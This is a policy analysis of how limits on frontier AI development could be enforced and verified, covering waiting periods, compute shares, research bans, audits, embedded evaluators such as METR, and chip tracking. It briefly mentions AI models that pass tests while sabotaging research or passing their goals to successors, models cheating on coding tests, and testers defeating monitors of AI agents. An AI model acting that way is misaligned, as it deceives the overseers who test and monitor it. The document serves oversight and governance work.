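
Researchers keep working with older models during the wait, so a 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days. If the new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor does, the company spends 14 days on work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, and so loses 2.3 days. The table gives the loss for other cases.

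| Effect of the new model on research speed | Loss from 14 days | Loss from 60 days | Loss from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A wait therefore holds developers back only a little when each model is a small improvement, and much more when progress is rapid. AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, because they would expect the rule to have little effect.

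The effect of a waiting period also depends on how often a company finishes a new model. If it finishes a frontier model every four months, its researchers can use the newest one for 106 of every 120 days under a 14-day wait, but for only 30 under a 90-day wait. Under the nine-month rule, they would always be working with a model two or three generations behind the newest.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits total 84 days, and even if each generation doubled the speed of research, they would set progress back by only 42 days.

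Amodei justifies the 14-day wait more by the supervision it allows than by the delay itself. Mynavi News reports that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model's properties before the model helps build the next one. He calls the wait a first small step, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Two weeks is long enough to run a standard set of tests, but probably too short to find a model that behaves well in tests and would still sabotage research or try to pass its own goals to its successor. The nine-month rule is better suited to that danger. AI Futures Project adds that a company would probably release a model to the public before its own researchers could use it, which would give the rest of society time to respond.

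To check a waiting period, an auditor needs the date when training ended, a log of which model handled each request, and a way to tell which requests were for research on later models. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to identify those requests with practice. Under Anthropic's version, someone also has to decide whether a model advances the frontier.

The date on which training finishes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer has some control over it. Post-training can continue for months, and a nearly finished model may already be better at research than any other model the company has. Anthropic's wording covers the 14 days after training but, read literally, not the time before. The nine-month rule does cover that time, because it permits only models that have finished training.

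Updates cause the opposite problem. If every small correction makes a model count as new, a company will leave known faults in the models its researchers use. But a company can post-train a nine-month-old model until it is nearly as good as the newest one if corrections never affect the model's age. A limit on the compute used for updates would help, although post-training can achieve a lot with little compute.

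A company can also get around a waiting period by using its new model to write training examples for an older model whose waiting period has ended. The older model gains some of the new model's ability and then does the research. The rules for a waiting period should therefore count writing training data as research.

### Compute shares

A rule on compute shares lets a company use its newest model for research but limits how much compute it can use for that research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside non-profits. At most 5% would remain for capability research, including training, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

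For a company with chips equal to a million H100s, the division would be:

| Use | Minimum or remaining share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | 70% | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 25% | 250,000 |
| Capability research and everything else | 5% | 50,000 |

The last row is still a large cluster. At 40% use, its capacity works out as follows:

- Speed: 50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
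- Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The company could therefore complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level of the California and New York thresholds, in 58 days while obeying the rule. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft treaty begins its ban, in 14 hours. If experiments and AI researchers took half of the 50,000 chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 116 days. A share rule slows such runs and makes them compete with other research, but capping their size requires a separate limit in FLOP.

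The period over which the shares are measured also matters. Five percent of the chips running all year perform as many operations as all the chips running for 18 days. If the shares were averaged over a year, the company could put all million chips on one run and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. It would be unlikely to cut off its customers for that long, but it could train at night when demand was low. Requiring the company to meet the shares every hour would prevent this, but would force it to keep chips idle whenever customers were scarce.

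A start-up that has yet to train its first model has nothing to serve to customers, so a 70% minimum would leave most of its chips idle. The rule needs a size threshold, or new companies could never catch up with existing ones.

Checking the shares requires knowing how many chips the company has, including rented ones, and what each group is doing. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors who have a privileged employee's access and could confirm that work labelled as customer service really served customers.

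Even genuine use by customers can feed back into training. It produces a record of what people ask and where the model fails, which the developer can train on. A friendly customer could also generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning rollouts on the developer's chips, grade them, and send back the best. If just 1% of the customers' share of chips were used this way, that would add 7,000 chips to the 50,000 that the rule allows, an increase of 14%.

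AI Futures Project proposes two rules against this leakage. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or any other data they save while serving customers.

The rule on customer data is easier to enforce, since an auditor can trace which files went into a training run. But unless the drafter made an exception, it could stop a company from using records of attempted misuse to train the filters that detect misuse.

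Enforcing the ban on bought data requires knowing how the seller made the data. A supplier can sell text as human work after a model wrote most of it, and an auditor can't reliably tell the difference. A customer could also publish its model output on the open web, where the developer would collect it. Two developers might become each other's customers, use each other's models for research, and record the work as external. An auditor who saw only one company's books would find nothing wrong, so auditors would have to compare records across companies.

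Setting the customer share at 100% would effectively pause capability work. AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap. It would be simple to enforce because all frontier training would be illegal. A company could still generate and store data for later training, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

A fixed percentage has another drawback, which AI Futures Project admits. It causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, but a slowdown is more useful later, when the risks are higher and better AI systems could help with safety. In the group's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

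### Bans on named research

A company that obeys both a waiting period and a share rule can still discover a much better training method. The MIRI draft treaty therefore restricts the research itself, on any number of chips. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's compute thresholds
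- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because efficient chips draw less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities.

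A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if the national government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, host or publish it. Scher and colleagues include these supporting acts so that a project can't escape the ban by spreading its work over several countries.

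Applications and general methods are hard to separate in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer mainly as a way to translate between languages. Under Article VIII, the project might have passed as application work until someone noticed how widely the method applied. To deal with this, the draft lets the division redefine the categories as research develops.

Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. The comparison supports having officials who make these decisions every day. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a broad ban is difficult because much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already spread through private companies.

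Inspectors would mainly monitor researchers. The United States and China would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000. Inspectors could closely monitor most of the few hundred critical staff, but could hardly do the same for everyone who attends the conferences.

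Training runs can also provide some evidence of forbidden research. Runs that need the treaty's approval may use only listed methods, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done such research. Inspectors would get this evidence only if the researchers used their discovery in a run that inspectors see. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

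Tracking people also doesn't detect research done by AI systems. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They were not very worried about this in August 2025, because models then didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much. METR's findings about Anthropic make that assessment harder to rely on now.

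### Who decides what counts as safety work

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A rule that stopped both capability and safety work would waste some of the time it gained. This is why Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its 14-day wait once it has confirmed that the new model is safe to use internally.

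Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The same method made chatbots far more useful and helped turn them into a business. Similarly, stopping a model from cheating on programming tests makes it both more honest and better at programming. Article VIII of the MIRI draft does not mention safety research among the kinds of research it restricts or the applications it encourages, so its officials would have to decide such cases too.

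An auditor could judge each project. In AI Futures Project's version, auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's frontier models. The government would then adjust the required amount of safety compute based on that estimate. This keeps company secrets private and lets researchers work on the real production system. But the company understands its research much better than the auditor does and has a strong incentive to describe a useful capability project as safety work.

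Compulsory publication relies on incentives instead. A company that ran capability research on its safety allowance would pay the whole cost of the computing and then give the results to its competitors. The auditor no longer has to decide what the research was for, only whether the company published it. AI Futures Project prefers this approach and would introduce it gradually:

1. The safety minimum starts at about 5% of compute, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent it all on capabilities.
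2. Companies publish all results and code from that compute, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.
3. Researchers can ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors make sure that any progress on capabilities comes out.
4. The minimum rises to around 25% once the arrangement produces useful safety work without too much progress on capabilities.

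Requiring publication also has drawbacks. A company may leave its best models and methods out of published work to protect them, which makes the research less informative about the systems that matter most. Some safety results are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model's help with a biological weapon. A company that waits six months to publish has sole use of the result during that time, so the rule needs a deadline.

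Any capability progress that results is available to everyone, including foreign competitors. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the safety share of compute contributes as much to capabilities as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would. If that is right, the spillover doubles the effective allowance for capability research.

The simplest rule has no exemptions, so an auditor would only have to establish whether the new model had been used for AI research of any kind. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its nine-month wait, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Dropping them would seriously hinder safety researchers, who could not use the best model for their work during those nine months.

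Distinguishing research on a model from research with it would help. People have to run a new model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule that prevented this would defeat its own purpose. Using the model as a researcher is different, even when the topic is safety, because the code it writes and the ideas it proposes could be used to build its successor. An auditor can usually tell from the logs whether a model was the subject of an experiment or was helping to run it, which is easier than judging whether the experiment was about safety.

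A rule could therefore always allow testing, but allow safety research with the new model only if the company published the results. AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule, under which a company would do all its safety research on the compute set aside for published work. Companies would then have much less reason to pass off capability work as safety research, because they would have to publish it. Some security work would still need an exception, since a company can't reasonably publish the weak points in its own defences.

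### Costs, rivals and companies that judge themselves

All of these rules hold back some useful work. A share rule probably does the least harm to the public, because it moves computing towards customers. A waiting period leaves older models available for every purpose. A research ban does the most harm, because a better training method would also make medical and scientific models cheaper. Scher and colleagues accept that harm because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. Fist and colleagues, who are less sure of the danger, want any intervention to impose only a small burden even if automated research turns out to be safe.

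The more common objection is about competition. Freedom Bunker points out that a wait of 60 to 90 days is a large share of any American company's lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. This objection is fair if only one company waits, but much weaker if a law makes every American company wait, because a company that finishes its model three months before its rival also finishes its wait three months earlier.

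Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave China less to copy. If Chinese companies came close anyway, the United States could relax its rules.

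These figures suggest that American researchers would still have better AI assistants than Chinese researchers with a 90-day wait, but could have worse ones with a nine-month wait, because the wait would be longer than the American lead. American companies might stay ahead anyway because they have more chips and experienced staff, but the nine-month rule looks risky unless China adopts a similar rule or the government is prepared to shorten the wait quickly.

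A different problem with Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is that the company itself decides when training has ended, which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Outsiders had doubts about Anthropic before it made the commitment. When it floated a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic said then that any pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed, and the same standard seems reasonable for a waiting period.

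Amodei proposes putting the rules into law and letting a government agency lengthen the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, because nothing in the plan ensures that officials will act well. A fixed number of days at least leaves officials less room for favouritism than a case-by-case judgement about what counts as safety research.

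Congress may take up the question soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders want AI legislation, though the White House may resist it. Some Democrats want to go well beyond a waiting period. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar promotes a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

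## What reporting, audits and embedded evaluators can establish

A regulator usually learns about a training run from the developer's report, so checking compliance with a limit starts there. Auditors can compare the report with the developer's other records, and evaluators who work inside the company can ask about things nobody wrote down.

### What a report contains and when it is due

The EU's rule is a useful example because it can require notice before a model crosses the threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will. Developers normally know in advance because they plan how long a run will take before committing thousands of chips to it. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each stage.

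| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough number of parameters and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate of compute |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
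| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | The actual total |

Erben and colleagues would require developers to give notice when they commit their chips, because the estimate is fairly reliable by then and most of the computing has yet to be done. Elsewhere in the study they put this moment three to four weeks before training, which would still leave the regulator little time to react.

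A developer could try to delay its notice by claiming it learned late that a training run would cross the threshold. If it claimed to learn this on the first day of training and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the meantime. The Commission's guidelines make this excuse hard to use because they require an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. That requirement is harder to apply to continuous training, which has no obvious starting point. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice should then be due once the developer commits to a schedule that will take the model over the threshold.

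The AI Act requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model has met or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues' recommendations cover most of what a useful report would contain:

- the expected FLOP, the method of estimate and its assumptions, such as the size of the data set and the rate of hardware failures
- the number and type of chips for each phase, and the network between them if they are at several sites
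- the number format and expected utilisation for each phase
- the start date, milestones, and shortest and longest likely duration
- the purpose of the run and the weights it starts from
- after training, the actual FLOP and the reasons for any difference from the estimate

I added the purpose and starting weights because a regulator needs them if experiments are exempt or if linked runs count together. Comparing expected and actual compute gives an auditor somewhere to start. If a run was due to take 24 days and took 49, the chips may have failed repeatedly, or the developer may have decided to train a more powerful model.

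The Commission can also demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to answer or giving misleading answers.

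These powers are most useful when a developer declares a compute total just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models must document their compute, training time and energy use even when the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can therefore ask a company that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP how it reached that figure, but it can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

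A developer can also satisfy a reporting duty without telling the regulator much. Mowshowitz, in a commentary on Amodei's second essay, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another "for real". Such gaming is a bigger problem for judgements about risk than for compute figures, because a regulator can precisely define chip counts and the dates of a training run, and punish false answers.

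### How an auditor tests a declared total

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 14 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 24 days. The declared total is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. But the developer actually trained the model on 28 trillion tokens over 49 days, using 1.68 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it should have notified the Commission.

An auditor can begin by comparing the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate. If the developer halved the reported number of tokens but gave the true dates, the estimates will differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues say honest estimates can differ by that much, so the gap is weak evidence of a false report. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. If the developer halved both the reported tokens and the reported days, the two estimates would match.

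The developer supplies all the inputs and, with care, can falsify them so that they agree, so the comparison is better at finding mistakes than fraud. It would catch a company that counted heavily repeated data only once, or one that used the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model when only a tenth were active.

The electricity utility keeps its own copy of the bill, which the developer would find hard to falsify. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the declared run would use about 8.1 gigawatt-hours and the real one roughly twice that. However, the bill covers the whole site, so the developer could say that the extra power went to serving customers. Electricity use is also a poor measure of FLOP, though better evidence of how long the chips were running, because chips still draw power while they wait for data.

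If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider has independent records of how many it used, for how long and how they were connected. Records showing ten thousand chips on a fast network for 49 days would contradict the declaration. The records give an upper limit on the size of the run, since the developer may have used some of the time for other jobs.

A developer could avoid this check by renting chips for half the run from another provider. The evidence is also weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from another government. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers prove their compliance with records they request from their cloud providers.

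Cluster logs offer more detail. The software that assigns jobs to chips records what ran, where and when, so an auditor can try to account for all the available time. A cluster of 20,000 chips provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the declared run used 5.8 million of them, or about 13%. The auditor would ask what the other 37.4 million were used for and trace a sample of the jobs to their code and results. The hidden half of the run would be among those hours, perhaps labeled as a customer service job.

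A developer controls its own logs and could falsify them to hide a training run. To hide it convincingly, the developer would also have to alter storage records, saved copies of the model and staff messages so that they all agreed. That would be difficult in a large company, but an auditor who reads only the logs won't notice any contradictions. Some technical methods don't rely on logs, but they need access to the chips or their network connections.

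Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from a model's test results. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. This works best for large discrepancies. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, doubling the compute improves a model about as much as eight months of algorithmic progress. An auditor who saw only the test results could not tell whether a developer had used twice the compute it declared or had methods eight months ahead.

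### Annual audits, the White House Accord and evaluators inside companies

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A yearly audit is often enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but a developer could start and finish a large training run between audits. The auditor might then find a violation too late to stop the training, though still in time for a penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors hired by the companies. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, which the broadcaster CNA reports as follows:

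- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for monitoring models' alignment and preventing unexpected access to computer systems.
- By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

None of these commitments limits training, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met all of them without measuring its training compute. If a later agreement added a compute limit, the same auditor could check it, but would need access to training records as well as safety procedures.

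Embedded evaluators can see work while it is under way. Amodei proposed them in September 2026. Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI then did the same. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including information about compute, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company.

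CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of what they write. METR, at the highest level, has access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those at the middle level.

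### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR had less access for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which relied on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. METR said at the time that its review practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies also let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved which private facts METR could publish. METR's *Updates* lists two further exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor each company's AI agents, and they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

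Under the arrangement announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to CNA, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

These exclusions would matter for some of the proposed limits. An evaluator can't make an independent parameter estimate without knowing how many parameters the model uses, which Anthropic may regard as part of its architecture. A rule on compute shares requires somebody to check that compute labeled "customer service" really serves customers, which is hard without seeing any customer data. The hardware estimate should still be possible if the evaluators can read the cluster's records.

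METR's best-known findings about Anthropic come from a different project, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, shared test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview staff. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

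The assessment shows what outsiders can learn with extensive access. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a document published by Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7. METR's comparable estimate was higher, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

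METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a regulator who received only compute reports could have missed it.

Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but anyone checking Anthropic's 14-day wait would need the exact dates. Evaluators inside the company could also check its claims about the delay in pre-training. Amodei said the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reports. An outsider can't tell how many of those were serious or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

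METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is good evidence that it reaches its own conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These disagreements also suggest that if a limit depends on a capability threshold, the developer should not be the one to decide when the threshold has been crossed. METR can publish its view, but it has no power to order Anthropic to stop.

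### Redactions and the complaint about access

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow further progress. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

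That concern is reasonable, but it should cause less trouble for a compute limit. An evaluator could report that no run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, or that pre-training had not begun before January, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but the claim would be much simpler than an estimate of how fast research is accelerating.

Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. He welcomes what they have done, but says protecting intellectual property has made full access expensive and inconvenient. CNA says Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during negotiations. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

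Experts also told CNA that they worry about evaluators' independence, because the companies choose them. A company could replace a strict evaluator with a more agreeable one. A government could reduce that risk by choosing the evaluator itself or by requiring the company to explain publicly why it stopped working with one.

The small number of evaluators is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people are probably too few to review everything Anthropic does. They might be enough to watch one large training run or confirm a start date, so they would be more useful for checking a narrow limit than for looking for danger in general.

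Admitting outsiders also gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody stole one of its access keys for public models after a researcher put an AI-written web application online with faulty password protection. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, though they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output. Access through company hardware, as at Anthropic, should reduce this risk because evaluators need to keep less data on their own systems.

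### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Amodei would also like companies to coordinate their limits, for example on training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. American companies that agreed to this among themselves could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, are illegal per se, meaning courts don't consider whether they had good effects. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

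A promise by rivals to train smaller models or delay training looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as per se illegal. Such a justification may not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

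Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by funding safety research jointly while each sets its own development schedule. Holland & Knight says a court would view such a plan very differently from a pacing agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but only part of what a pacing agreement would need. The firm therefore recommends involving the government and possibly passing a new exemption. Amodei also acknowledges that some coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

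Each company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, which is partly why Anthropic could start by doing so. Checking a joint limit carries more antitrust risk, because companies that exchanged start dates and planned run sizes would be sharing valuable information about future products. It would be safer for each company to give its figures to an evaluator or a government agency, which would tell the others only whether it had complied. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

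### Whistleblowers and interviews

Staff can answer questions that are hard to settle from records, such as why a company started a run or whether a job had a misleading name. They may also know about work the company never declared. An auditor who tests a declared total could easily miss a second cluster that appears in none of the documents, but the people who set it up would know about it.

The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports, confidentiality for people who give their names, and protection from retaliation. They would include cloud providers' staff, who don't depend on the AI developer for their jobs and might notice one customer using thousands of chips for weeks. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an employee with valuable company shares or a work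 visa. It would help to make clear that confidentiality agreements don't prevent anyone from reporting a violation to the regulator.

The chance that someone reports a forbidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 64% if 50 people know, but 10% if only five do. These figures are made up, and in practice colleagues influence one another, but the example shows why a company might divide a secret project into parts that most of its staff would not recognise.

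Auditors can interview staff rather than wait for someone to volunteer information. Ideally, they choose whom to interview and no managers are present. CNA reports that METR has asked companies to allow private interviews. An auditor can ask several people separately about the same training run and compare their answers with the logs.

Asking employees factual questions is likely to work better than asking them for estimates. During METR's assessment, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. They could probably have answered a factual question, such as which cluster they used in September, with much more confidence.

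Whistleblowing may work less well in a closed state. An employee there may have no independent regulator or court to turn to, and contacting a foreign inspector could count as treason. The authorities can monitor messages, stop people from leaving and punish their families. If these dangers cut each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one person in a group of 50 reports falls from 64% to 5%. Interviews are also less reliable, because people who expect the government to learn what they said have good reason to repeat the official account.

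Defections sometimes expose a closed state's secrets. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then gave UN inspectors a large collection of documents that it had withheld. But the inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years by then, and many frontier training runs take less than six months. A treaty with a closed state could include protected interviews and offers of asylum, but it would be unwise to rely on them to discover a secret data centre.

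## Finding the chips and the data centres

A developer can pass every audit of its declared clusters and still do forbidden work on a secret one. Suppose a country owns chips equal to two million H100s, declares 99% of them, and lets inspectors monitor those perfectly. The hidden 1% is equal to 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about 35 hours. They could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months.

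Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total. They therefore reject the argument, made by some people, that inspectors can ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. For example, 20,000 hidden chips could do the same work even if the world had 200 million others.

*How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy from July 2026, divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding existing chips elsewhere. According to the paper, the first two should remain feasible even under low compute limits, because inspectors can track chips individually and, as a last resort, shut down a facility or halt chip production. The third task is likely to fail first, because hidden facilities get harder to find as they get smaller, and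 it has also received less attention. Of the eight proposed agreements in the comparison, two include no method of detecting hidden facilities.

### Building an inventory of chips

An inventory of new chips can start at the factory. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

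Inspectors could also compare suppliers' records with the chipmaker's. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a component made mostly by three companies. If those companies delivered 5.5 million stacks and the chipmaker reported one million finished chips, half a million stacks would be unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100,000 undeclared chips, though some of the stacks might be in a warehouse or on defective chips.

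Sales records extend the inventory to chips already sold by tracing them from the chip designer to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then to distributors and data centre owners. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. A government that knows who owns a chip can demand the chip's location from the owner, but an outside researcher usually can't.

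Owners would also have to register their chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to give the treaty's technical body a list of its clusters, including locations, serial numbers and network connections. The country would update the list every 90 days and request approval at least 14 days before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise claim that working chips had been scrapped.

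Chips could help confirm their own locations. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

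This would distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but might not distinguish Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, from Singapore, just across the strait. MIRI also warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and fake the chip's location by using the key to respond from another computer near the server. Existing chips would need a software update to take part, and an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could decline to install it.

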